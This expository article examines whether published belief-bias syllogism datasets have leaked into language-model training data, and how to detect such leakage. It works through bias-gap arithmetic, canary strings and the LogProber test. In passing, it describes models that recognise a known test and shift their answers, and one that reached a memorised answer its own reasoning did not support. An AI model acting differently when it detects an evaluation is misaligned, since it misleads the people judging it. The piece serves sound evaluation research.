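# Leakage of published belief-bias syllogism datasets into language-model training data

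## What belief-bias items measure and how a leak would hide the bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because its conclusion is unbelievable. Psychologists have tested people for it since at least the 1920s, mostly with short formal arguments called syllogisms. In recent years, researchers have given language models the same kind of problem.

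Developers often use a language model as an AI judge, which assesses arguments or answers that others wrote. Belief-bias items seem to offer an easy way to test whether a judge assesses the reasoning or merely agrees with the conclusion. But many of these items are public, some published more than forty years ago, and language models learn from enormous collections of public text. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in that training text. A contaminated judge could answer from memory and look unbiased when it is not.

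### Four kinds of item

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two classes with "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, whatever the subject matter. Believability is a separate property that measures how plausible the conclusion is to someone with ordinary knowledge of the world. Crossing validity with believability gives four kinds of item. The examples below are lightly reworded from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), whose experiment set the pattern for most later work. The percentages show how often participants accepted each kind of argument as valid.

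| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92%) | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (46%) |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92%) | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. (8%) |

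People tend to mistake the invalid argument with the believable conclusion for a valid one. It is invalid because its premises would be true and its conclusion false in a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes and some cheap, non-addictive cigarettes also exist. Most readers don't look for such a counterexample because they already know that many addictive things are not cigarettes.

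Valid-believable and invalid-unbelievable items are congruent, so a reader who judged them by belief alone would get them right. The same reader would get every incongruent item wrong, because validity and believability conflict in those items.

Evans and colleagues gave 24 students one problem of each kind. They put the premises in passages of about 80 words written like newspaper items, told the students to treat everything in the passage as true, and asked whether the conclusion necessarily followed. A separate group had rated the conclusions for believability on a seven-point scale. The believable ones were rated near the top, but the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below the middle, so "unbelievable" here means doubtful more than absurd. Even so, belief had a large effect. Students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid.

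Critics of earlier studies had attributed the apparent bias to misread premises. People often take "all A are B" to mean that all B are A, and the error can look like bias. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using only "no" and "some" premises, which mean the same thing when their terms are swapped. Two further experiments tested other explanations. In one, with 64 students, some saw the premises without a passage and some did not have to explain their answers. The students accepted 86% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 62% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 66% and 13%. In the other, the instructions to 32 students stressed logical necessity more heavily. The effect persisted, with acceptance rates of 91% and 53% for valid arguments and 67% and 6% for invalid ones.

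How belief affects reasoning has been harder to settle. A conclusion's believability might weaken people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, or it might only make them more willing to say "valid". In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and mostly supported the second explanation. Across all the studies, believability did not affect how well people told valid from invalid arguments, though its effect seemed to differ between more and less able reasoners. If AI judges are similar, a judge could be quite good at logic and still be badly biased.

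### When the label depends on a convention

The answer key for such a test is mostly beyond dispute. In *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited*, Zong and Lin (2024) count 256 forms of syllogism (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), because each of the three statements can take four types and the term shared by the premises can sit in four arrangements. Of these, 24 can be valid, 15 without qualification and nine only if the classes in question have members.

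The argument "all unicorns are horned; all unicorns are horses; so some horses are horned" is valid in traditional logic but invalid in modern logic. In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all unicorns" implies that unicorns exist. In modern logic, the premises mean "if anything is a unicorn, then it is horned" and "if anything is a unicorn, then it is a horse". Both are trivially true if there are no unicorns, so they don't imply that any actual horse is horned.

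Public datasets do not agree on which reading to use. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a research competition in judging syllogisms, follows the traditional one. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, searched its 960 published items for two of the nine disputed forms and found seven candidates of one form, all labelled "valid". Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) report in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* that the organisers confirmed the convention to them. By contrast, *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) lists only the fifteen unconditional forms. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) counts pairs of premises instead, and finds that 27 of the 64 possible pairs have at least one valid conclusion, provided that every class has members and the conclusion may run in either direction.

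The choice between the modern and traditional answer keys can affect a score more than anything else. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested models on only the 24 forms, all of which are valid by the traditional key. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, accepted the fifteen that are also valid by the modern key and rejected the other nine every time, in English and in Chinese. It therefore scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5% by the traditional one. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted practically everything and so scored 100% by the traditional key.

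A judge that has memorised a dataset's labels gets the disputed items "right" whichever convention the labels follow, while one that reasons by the other convention loses marks. A judge working from memory would also get credit for reproducing plain mistakes, such as the ten wrong labels that Kartáč and colleagues found while checking their system's errors on 500 published items. Disputed forms can also imitate belief bias if they cluster in one combination of validity and believability. If all seven candidates that Akinfaderin and Diallo found had been among the 240 valid items with unbelievable conclusions, a judge using modern logic would have lost about three percentage points on those items for reasons unrelated to belief.

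### The bias gap

Syllogisms are suitable for vetting a judge because whether their reasoning is sound has, apart from matters of convention, a definite answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the conclusion. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* provides a precedent for scoring individuals this way. It describes a procedure with four pairs of syllogisms, each containing one congruent and one incongruent item. A participant shows bias on a pair by getting the congruent item right and the incongruent one wrong. This pairing helps separate belief bias from weak logic in general. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* scored people on eight conflict items only, so a low score could come from either.

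The usual measure for models, the bias gap, makes the same comparison over a whole dataset by subtracting accuracy on incongruent items from accuracy on congruent items. For the students in the 1983 experiments, the gap was 65 points in the first experiment, about 39 in the second and about 50 in the third. (The third figure uses the accuracy of about 92.5% on congruent items implied by the published table, although the text gives 97%.) When the four combinations of validity and believability have equal numbers of items, the gap also equals the average increase in acceptance when a conclusion is believable. In the first experiment, the increase was 46 points for valid arguments and 84 for invalid ones, which averages to 65.

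Language models also show belief bias. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used newly written items and found that models and people both erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions regardless of the logic. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used a measure equivalent to the bias gap. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without first writing out its reasoning, it averaged 99% on congruent syllogisms and 64% on incongruent ones, a gap of 35 points. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) compared 14 models and reported gaps from under 2 points for the best to 46.9 for the worst.

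That last range needs careful interpretation because the four cells were very unequal in size. Half of the 160 items used made-up words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted these as unbelievable. Their totals imply 64 invalid-unbelievable items but only 18 valid-believable ones. A judge that answered "invalid" to every item would show no gap if the cells were equal, but with these cells it would score 78% on the congruent items and 26% on the incongruent ones, a gap of 52 points.

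A negative gap means that the judge does better when logic and belief conflict, which suggests overcorrection. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the absolute value of the gap, so a judge with a gap of 5 points and one with a gap of −5 points get the same score.

### What a leak can supply

The most damaging leak is an item together with its answer, for instance from a dataset file with a column of labels. The judge can then give the remembered answer instead of working it out, which is called label recall. Label recall doesn't depend on logic or belief, so it produces correct answers even on the items where bias would have caused errors.

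Items often leak without their labels, as when someone reprints the problems from an experiment without marking which are valid. The model then has no label to recall, though the wording may still be familiar. Such a leak might also make the bias slightly worse, because each copy adds a sentence like "some cigarettes are not addictive" to the text that shapes the model's beliefs.

A third possibility arises in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples with desired answers. If the set includes belief-bias items, the model may learn a pattern in the answers instead of logic. The simplest such pattern is that a three-line argument with a believable conclusion is probably invalid. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* defines its conflict items as invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so a model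 could get a perfect score on a test made up only of those items by always answering "no".

Fine-tuning can also change the gap without any leaked items. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after training to follow instructions. It measured bias as the difference between accuracy on congruent arguments about real things and accuracy on arguments with invented words. For invalid arguments, the score rose from 0.04 in the original GPT-3 to 0.65 in a tuned version, and from 0.03 to 0.39 in Google's T5. Part of the rise may be because the untuned models were guessing, since a model that guesses would score near zero on this measure. Still, a change in the gap after fine-tuning is poor evidence of a leak by itself.

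Finally, the training data may contain many syllogisms with the same forms but different subject matter. There are only 256 forms, and as Zong and Lin point out, checking an argument's form against the list of valid ones is enough to tell whether any standard syllogism is valid. This seems a legitimate method, and a model that had memorized the list would also be right about items written after its training data were collected. But its success would be weak evidence that it would show as little belief bias when judging a newspaper column or a legal brief, where the arguments are not limited to these forms.

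Label recall is easy to confuse with test recognition, in which a model detects that an item belongs to a known kind of test and changes its behaviour without recalling the answer. Recall is limited to the items that leaked, but recognition would extend to new items of the same design, so just writing new syllogisms would not prevent it.

The other is remembering that a conclusion is true, which is the source of belief bias itself and requires no leak. A model only needs to know, for example, that cigarettes are addictive. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) isolated the effect using pairs of short sentences rather than syllogisms. The experiment replaced each premise with a random one, so that the conclusion no longer followed. Models were still more likely to say that it followed if they had separately rated the conclusion as attested. On syllogisms,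 Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the confusion to the models' internal activity. The pattern that distinguishes "valid" from "invalid" verdicts closely resembled the one that distinguishes "true" from "false", and adding the "true" pattern to a model's activity flipped its verdicts on validity.

Remembered facts widen the bias gap, while remembered labels narrow it. A model trained on more public text may well remember more of both.

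### The arithmetic of a hidden gap

Suppose a judge scores 95% on congruent items and 65% on incongruent ones when it has to work out the answers, close to Qwen2.5-32B's scores. Its true gap is 30 points. If it recalls the correct label for a share *m* of the items of each kind and works out the rest as before, it scores *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.95 on congruent items and *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.65 on incongruent ones. The measured gap is then (1 − *m*) × 30 points.

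| Share recalled (*m*) | Congruent | Incongruent | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 65% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 82.5% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 93% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 3 |

At *m* = 0.8, someone choosing a judge would see scores of 99% and 93% and would probably be satisfied, even though the same judge's scores still differ by 30 points on arguments that were not in its training data.

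The remaining 6-point gap is hard to distinguish from noise on a test of ordinary size. The competition's main test had 191 items, about 48 per cell. With cells of that size, the standard error on a gap between 99% and 93% is nearly 3 points, so the gap is borderline significant, and at *m* = 0.9 it is well within the noise. Kartáč and colleagues made a similar point using the competition's measure, which averages differences between cells. An unbiased model that is 98% accurate should still show an effect of about 2.3 points on that test by chance. Only four of the submissions they examined differed significantly from an unbiased model.

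A small gap does not point to a leak either. Trippas and colleagues use a model in which each argument produces some impression of strength, and the reasoner says "valid" when that impression passes a threshold, which is lower for believable conclusions. In that model, the 95/65 judge has valid and invalid arguments about 2 standard deviations apart, and belief shifts its threshold by about 1.3. If the shift stays the same but the judge's logic improves until the separation is 4.3, it scores 99.7% and 93.6%. The gap is again 6 points, with no leak and the same pull towards belief. Changing the prompt can also shrink the gap. When Bertolazzi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B reason step by step, its gap fell from 35 points to just under 10, although its training data were the same in both runs.

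The formula assumes that the recalled labels match the answer key, that recall always overrides whatever the judge would have worked out, and that the cells are equal in size. It also assumes that the recalled items are no easier or harder for the judge than the others. This last assumption matters more than it seems to, because recall only helps on items the judge would otherwise have got wrong. At *m* = 0.8, the gap could stay as high as 20 points if the judge could have solved most of the remembered items anyway. If the remembered items included all its errors on incongruent items and none of its errors on congruent ones, the gap would be −5 points.

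The formula also assumes that congruent and incongruent items are recalled equally often, which may not be true. Researchers explaining belief bias often use an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, which is an incongruent item, because it is the striking case. Trippas and colleagues open with one about roses and flowers, and Poddar and colleagues include a close variant in their table of examples. If a judge recalled 80% of incongruent items and no congruent ones, it would score 95% on congruent items and 93% on incongruent ones, and the gap would nearly vanish. At 86% recall of incongruent items the gap is zero, and at higher recall it is negative. The opposite imbalance exaggerates the bias. With 80% recall of congruent items only, the scores are 99% and 65%, a gap of 34 points.

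Test recognition can affect the scores differently. Suppose the 95/65 judge initially scores 97% on valid-believable items, 93% on invalid-unbelievable, 75% on valid-unbelievable and 55% on invalid-believable. It then recognises the format and becomes more likely to reject believable conclusions. It now correctly rejects 95% of the invalid-believable items but also wrongly rejects a third of the valid-believable ones. Its congruent score drops to 80%, its incongruent score rises to 85%, and the gap is −5 points. If it recognises only about six items in seven and judges the rest as before, its overcorrection on the recognised items cancels its original bias on the rest, so both scores are about 82% and the gap is zero.

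Label recall cannot produce those numbers, because recalling correct labels only raises accuracy. Overcorrection lowers accuracy in one cell, the valid arguments with believable conclusions, where logic and belief both favour answering "valid". In this example, accuracy in that cell falls from 97% to 67% on the items that the judge recognises. A table of all four accuracies would show this drop, but the gap alone does not.

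## Where the published items are and whether training data contain them

A judge can recall an item's label only if the judge's training data contained both the item and the answer. Belief-bias items have become public in several ways over the past four decades, some of which keep an item closer to its answer than others.

Journal articles, the oldest source, typically print a few sample arguments and give the answers in a heading or in the discussion. Doctoral theses often reprint the full list in an appendix. Lecturers copy the best examples into slides and exercise sheets, sometimes with solutions. Lampinen and colleagues said they did not reuse old problems from psychology because those problems appear in articles and course materials.

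More recently, researchers have posted whole datasets on code repositories such as GitHub. Each item usually has its own record, with the answer in a separate field, which is convenient for testing but also means that a web crawler can collect the item and its label together. Other researchers then copy the files into new collections. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) describe one example in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. BIG-bench, a very large public collection of tests for language models, was the source of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, which became a standard test of reasoning. Leading models now score above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, which Kazemi and colleagues attribute to rapid progress in the models. A high score is not by itself evidence of a leak.

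### The main datasets

Five sets come up most often in work on language models.

| Set | Public since | Size | Language | Where the items are | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, formal-fallacies task | 2022 or earlier | About 14,000 | English | GitHub | Included |
| Lampinen and colleagues | 2022 | 48 syllogisms, plus versions with nonsense words | English | Some in the paper, other data on request | Given for the printed items |
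| NeuBAROCO | 2023 | In Japanese, under 800 inference items and under 100 multiple-choice | English and Japanese | GitHub | Included |
| BIS Reasoning 1.0 | 2025 | 5,000 | Japanese | Example in the paper | Always "yes" |
| SemEval-2026 Task 11 | September 2025 | 960 for training, 191 in the main test | English, with 11 more languages in some tests | GitHub | Included for training; unclear for the test |

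The formal-fallacies task in BIG-bench asks whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but it is not really a belief-bias test. Many of its arguments are about things like who is related to whom or which football clubs someone supports. People have no prior beliefs about those conclusions, so the items can't be sorted into congruent and incongruent. The task matters here mainly because the most direct evidence of exposure concerns BIG-bench.

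*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) has a different weakness because all 5,000 of its items are valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so the right answer is always "yes". A model could get full marks without remembering any items if it had learned this fact about the set or was inclined to say "yes". The set also has no congruent items, so measuring a bias gap requires data from another source.

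Nguyen and colleagues also ran the models on more than 300 belief-inconsistent syllogisms from the older NeuBAROCO. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, scored 7% on BIS Reasoning and 61% on NeuBAROCO, and GPT-4o scored 80% and 94%. GPT-5-mini showed the reverse, with 99.7% on BIS Reasoning and 92% on NeuBAROCO. The first two models' higher scores on NeuBAROCO could reflect a leak, but the comparison can't separate a leak from differences between the two tests. For example, NeuBAROCO as a whole also includes invalid arguments. If the 300 did too, a model that tended to answer "no" would fail almost everything in BIS Reasoning and still do reasonably well on NeuBAROCO, without having seen either.

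### SemEval-2026 Task 11

The competition's data is the most recent of the five sets and has the best-documented release. According to the SemEval task site, the training data was due on 1 September 2025 and the test data on 1 December, and the competition was to run from 10 January to 2 February 2026. The site links to a public GitHub repository for the training and test files.

Each training record has an identifier, the text of the syllogism, and two true-or-false fields, "validity" and "plausibility". In the site's example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. Its validity is "false" and its plausibility is "true", which makes it an incongruent item. The organisers said they would leave the plausibility field out of the test set.

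The competition had four parts. In the first, systems judged validity in English. The second added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to identify the relevant ones. The other two parts repeated these tasks in twelve languages, including German, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu, though the training data was only in English.

The organisers measured overall accuracy and two kinds of content effect. The "intra-plausibility" effect compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments whose conclusions are equally plausible. The "cross-plausibility" effect compares accuracy on plausible and implausible arguments that are either all valid or all invalid. Each effect is the average of two differences, and the total content effect is the average of the two effects.

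The judge from the earlier example scored 97% on valid-believable items, 75% on valid-unbelievable, 55% on invalid-believable and 93% on invalid-unbelievable. Ignoring signs, its intra-plausibility differences are 42 and 18 points, and its cross-plausibility differences are 22 and 38. Both pairs average 30, so the total content effect is 30, the same as the bias gap. But a judge that calls every argument valid has a bias gap of zero, an intra-plausibility effect of 100 and a total content effect of 50. So a preference for one answer can produce a large total content effect even when belief plays no role.

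According to the site, the ranking would use the ratio of accuracy to total content effect. A leak could greatly increase a plain ratio of this kind. The example judge has an accuracy of 80% and an effect of 30, a ratio of about 2.7. If it recalled the labels of 80% of the items, its accuracy would rise by a fifth, to 96%, and its effect would fall to 6, which would raise the ratio sixfold, to 16.

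It is unclear from the site whether the organisers put the answers in the test files or posted them after the competition. This matters less than it would for most tests, because outsiders can work out the answers to syllogisms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a language model and pattern-matching rules to reduce each argument to its form, then looked up the form in a table of the 24 valid ones. Their system got a perfect combined score. Anyone could run the same procedure on the test file and publish the results, so a model could be trained on correct labels even if the organisers never released them.

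Some teams also trained models on the competition's training set, as intended. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added copies of the arguments with placeholders instead of real-world terms. The model reached 96.34% accuracy. A judge built on such a model should not be tested on the same items it was trained on. Its score on the test set also needs careful interpretation, because the organisers designed the test to contain the same types of syllogism as the training data.

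A model whose training text ends before September 2025 can't have learned from the set's released files. For later models, any large crawl could plausibly include the training items and their labels.

### Writing new items

Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the problem by writing their own syllogisms by hand, in twelve groups of four. The four arguments in a group use the same three classes, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and cover every combination of validity and believability. This keeps the vocabulary roughly equal across the combinations, so a model can't do better on one just because its words are more familiar. They avoided conclusions of the form "some X are not Y" because negation is hard for both people and models. They also made a second version of each argument with nonsense words.

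They relied on their own intuitions about which conclusions people would find believable, as Evans and colleagues had in 1983, and then checked their intuitions against participants' ratings. They gave the problems to people recruited online and to five language models: DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

All five models showed belief bias on the syllogisms. Results were more mixed on two other tasks with new items. In the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule, three models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the advantage was marginal in the other two. In the second task, the models completed simple comparisons, such as "if seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are…", and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

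Because the syllogisms were new, models trained before their publication could not have recalled them verbatim. This is most certain for Chinchilla, which came out in March 2022, a few months before the first version of the paper. PaLM 2 came out in 2023, after that version was online, so the dates alone don't rule out some exposure. Even if PaLM 2 had seen the syllogisms, recalling their labels would have reduced its belief bias on them, so remembered answers did not cause that bias.

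The experiment does not show how much contamination would have changed the scores. Measuring that would have required testing the same models on old and new items of equal difficulty. Now that the paper has been published, its items can no longer be assumed to be absent from the training data of later models. The paper prints one valid argument with a believable conclusion from each of the twelve groups, all four arguments from one group, and an invalid argument about diamonds with its answer. These make up at least 16 of the 48 realistic syllogisms, of which 13 are congruent and only three are incongruent.

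This leak is lopsided and not very harmful. If the 95/65 judge from the first section had memorized all 16 answers correctly, its scores would rise to about 98% and 69%, and its gap would shrink only from 30 points to 28. It would have got most of those answers right anyway. A file with all 48 items and their labels would do far more damage than the paper, because it would supply the other 21 incongruent answers.

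### BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data

Developers rarely confirm that a particular test was in their training data, but OpenAI did so for BIG-bench. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says in a footnote that OpenAI checked for contamination and found that portions of BIG-bench "were inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

The footnote is good evidence because it comes from OpenAI, the one organisation that could inspect the data, but it does not identify which of BIG-bench's more than 200 tasks the portions came from. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gives no details in the report of how it assembled the data, so outsiders can't check whether the formal-fallacies files were included. Even if they were, a model trained on them might not have memorised many of the answers.

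The report also describes how OpenAI handled partial exposure. GPT-4's training data contained a minority of the questions in the human exams used to test it. OpenAI scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. A developer that knew which belief-bias items were in its training data could do the same, but it should compare the scores separately in each of the four cells. Removing those items from only one side of the bias gap could shift the measured gap in either direction.

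### Canary strings

To help keep its tasks out of training data, BIG-bench includes a canary string in the task files, a long code that appears nowhere in ordinary writing. Developers can search their training text for the code and remove every document that contains it. This works only if developers do the filtering and people who copy the files keep the code attached.

The code also gives people without access to the training data a crude test. A model is very unlikely to guess the code, so one that can reproduce it must have been exposed to it somewhere. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4*, a link post from October 2024, reports that the base version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could both reproduce it. Testers have also got the code out of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same of Claude 3 Opus and two models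 from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another LessWrong post, goes further than the evidence allows when it takes the reproduced code as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. People also put the code in blog posts and forum discussions about AI testing, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes, and a model could have learned it there. The reproduced code shows that the training data included at least one document containing it, but not that the document held test items, let alone items from the formal-fallacies task.

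Evidence about individual tasks is more useful. The October 2024 post describes a test in which GPT-4's base version reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks: the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (a set of visual puzzles), simple arithmetic, a measure of social bias, and "Convince Me". The formal-fallacies task was not among the four. The post does not name the other fifteen, so GPT-4 may have failed to reproduce the formal-fallacies task or may never have been tested on it.

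The explanations for Gemini and Claude differ. Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, confirmed that the company does not filter on the canary string and instead looks for the text of the benchmarks. *reasons to care about canary strings* argues that this method is weaker, because it lets through discussions and transcripts that the string would have flagged. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied under the post that it is stronger, because it also catches copies of questions that lack the string. The two methods miss different documents, and a developer can use both.

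In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document that describes the model's training and testing, Anthropic says that it removed documents containing the BIG-bench code from the training data. Yet the model can reproduce the code. Some copies may have had line breaks or other changes that the filter didn't recognise, but Anthropic's public statements don't establish whether this happened.

The dispute is mostly irrelevant to belief-bias items. An article from 1983 and a lecturer's exercise sheet have no canary string, and the sample record on the SemEval site has none among its four fields. A developer could find such items only by searching for their text, and only if it had included them in its list of search targets. A model that can't reproduce the BIG-bench canary string may still have been trained on many syllogisms.

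### Searching the training text

The most direct way to check whether training data contain the published items is to search the data. Some developers publish their training data in full, but no published study appears to have searched them for belief-bias items.

Existing surveys provide little evidence on whether training data contain the belief-bias items. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) pools cases of contamination that researchers submitted to a common database. It lists BIG-bench under GPT-4. Its entries for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus cover popular tests of skills such as summarising, translation and general knowledge, but no belief-bias set. That absence would be expected if nobody had checked for one, since the database can only contain what people looked for.

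Most searches of this kind use exact matching. The researcher cuts a test item into overlapping runs of words or characters and looks for each run in the training text. The CONDA report describes versions that use 13-word runs, 50-character runs, and the whole item. Shorter runs find more copies but also produce more false alarms.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, shows that such a search can find leaked test items, but that the matches need to be checked by hand. In a word-unscrambling task, many of the overlaps were trivial strings such as "kayak = kayak". The training data did contain 132 of the test's Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, though in a different format. These are probably the closest parallel to syllogisms in that paper, since both are short items written by researchers and widely reprinted. For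 a test of everyday physical reasoning, the data included some of the web pages that the question writers had used, but not the answers, which were still hidden.

Exact matching works particularly badly for syllogisms because they are short and easy to rearrange. The first section gave this valid argument: "No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes." It has 16 words, so it contains only four 13-word runs. Swapping the two premises does not change the logic, but the two versions then share at most nine words in a row, and a 13-word search would miss the copy. A 50-character search that ignored spaces and punctuation would also miss it, because the longest shared run is only 46 letters.

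The items are also hard to search for because Evans and colleagues used newspaper-style passages, whose arguments later writers usually reduce to three lines. A search for the three lines may miss the original passage, and a search for either version would miss a Japanese translation.

Developers' filters have the same difficulty. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two besides the canary filter. The first removes a document if it contains at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. The second removes a document if more than 40% of its 20-token sequences match a test (a token is a word or part of a word). An article that reprints four syllogisms, one of each kind, would get past the first filter even with all the answers, and would also get past the second if the syllogisms took up only a page of it. In any case, Anthropic applied the exact-match filter to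 the tests on which it reports results, and its summary of those tests includes no belief-bias set.

Anthropic found that even tests on its list remained in the training data. The data still contained rephrased questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.5 derived a wrong fraction and then gave the correct final answer, 237, which did not follow from it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) warned that contamination might have inflated that model's score of 99.79% on the 2025 exam. Rephrased syllogisms would be at least as hard to catch as these mathematics questions, and few developers have a reason to look for them.

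A search for belief-bias items would therefore have to be looser than exact matching. It could look for passages where an item's three class names, such as "cigarettes", "addictive" and "cheap", occur close together, and have a person read the results. It could also compare meanings instead of words, as *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) did to find semantic duplicates of coding and puzzle benchmarks in the training data of the open model Olmo 3. But a valid syllogism about cigarettes and an invalid one can differ only in which premise contains "no" and which contains "some", so a search that treated the two as equivalent would give one of them the wrong label.

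## Tests of whether a model already knows an item

Outsiders can test whether a model already knows an item even when its developer keeps the training text private. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than new text, so unusually accurate predictions of an item can suggest that the model was trained on it. Researchers have tried such tests on riddles, personality questionnaires, exam questions and code, but apparently not on belief-bias syllogisms.

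### Surprise at the wording of a question

A language model processes text as tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can feed it a published question and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a probability of 100%, about −0.7 for 50%, and about −4.6 for 1%.

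Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *LogProber*, built a test for short questions on these numbers. It has four steps:

1. Record the log-probability of each token in the question, leaving out the answer.
2. Keep a running total. In a familiar text, the later tokens are almost certain and add next to nothing, so the total levels off early. In a new text it keeps falling.
3. Sort the values and add them up, to measure how flat the curve is.
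4. Take the logarithm of the size of the result. Yax and colleagues call this the Safe Score and treat anything below 1 as a sign of contamination.

The test uses the question rather than the answer because a model can confidently predict an answer that was not in its training data. Yax and colleagues give the example of asking for the next character in 17817817817817817. Many models answer "8" with near certainty, though the question is very unlikely to be in their training data. The wording of a question is much harder to predict if the model was not trained on it.

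The third step is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. In the prose, Yax and colleagues sort the running totals and add them up. In the pseudocode, they sort the individual tokens' log-probabilities, divide them by the length of the text and take a cumulative sum. These methods can give different results. Suppose one four-token text has log-probabilities of −4, −1, 0 and 0, and another has the same values in reverse order. The running totals add up to −19 for the first text and −6 for the second, but the pseudocode gives both the same score because sorting the tokens discards their order.

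The pseudocode is also ambiguous, since a cumulative sum is a list and the next line needs a single number. If that number is the final total, the score is the logarithm of the average surprise per token. The paper reports a score of 2.64 for one set of questions, which would then mean an average surprise of 14 per token, but guessing uniformly among Llama's 32,000 tokens would average only 10.4. The published scores almost certainly came from some other calculation, so anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper should set a new threshold instead of using 1.

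### Old and new trick questions

Yax and colleagues first tried LogProber on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p. Psychologists have reprinted the questions so often that most models have probably seen them. For comparison, the researchers used seven rewritten versions, such as one about a scarf and a hat. These came out well after Llama 1 7B, the model they tested, was trained.

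The old questions averaged −0.40 and the new ones 2.64, on opposite sides of the threshold. Differences in style could explain part of that gap. For example, one of the new questions contains the typo "40hours", and typos are hard to predict. A training experiment removed this problem by using the same seven new questions throughout. The researchers mixed them into a public set of 52,000 instruction examples, trained the model on each question 30 times, and varied which part of the text it learned to predict.

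| What the model learned to predict | LogProber result | Accuracy on the seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither question nor answer | Unfamiliar (2.98) | Ordinary |
| Question and answer | Familiar (−0.83) | Very high |
| Question only | Familiar | No improvement |
| Answer only | Unfamiliar | High |

The bottom row should worry anyone vetting a judge. In answer-only training, the model reads the question, but the training corrects only errors in the answer. The model learns which answer goes with the question without being trained to predict the question's words. Those words therefore remain hard for it to predict, and LogProber detects no leakage even though the model has learned the answers.

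Developers often fine-tune models to follow instructions in this way. If a fine-tuning set included belief-bias items with their labels, a judge could have memorized the labels and still pass the test. The question-only row shows the opposite error, in which an item that leaked without its label would still look contaminated.

Tests based on a model's answers can flag questions it never trained on if it answers them confidently. Yax and colleagues compared LogProber with CDD, an existing method that samples many answers to the same question and treats close similarity among them as a sign of contamination. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and held back another 100. LogProber distinguished the two groups with 98% accuracy. CDD flagged both groups, and it also flagged both in a model that had trained on neither, because that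 model was confident in its answers.

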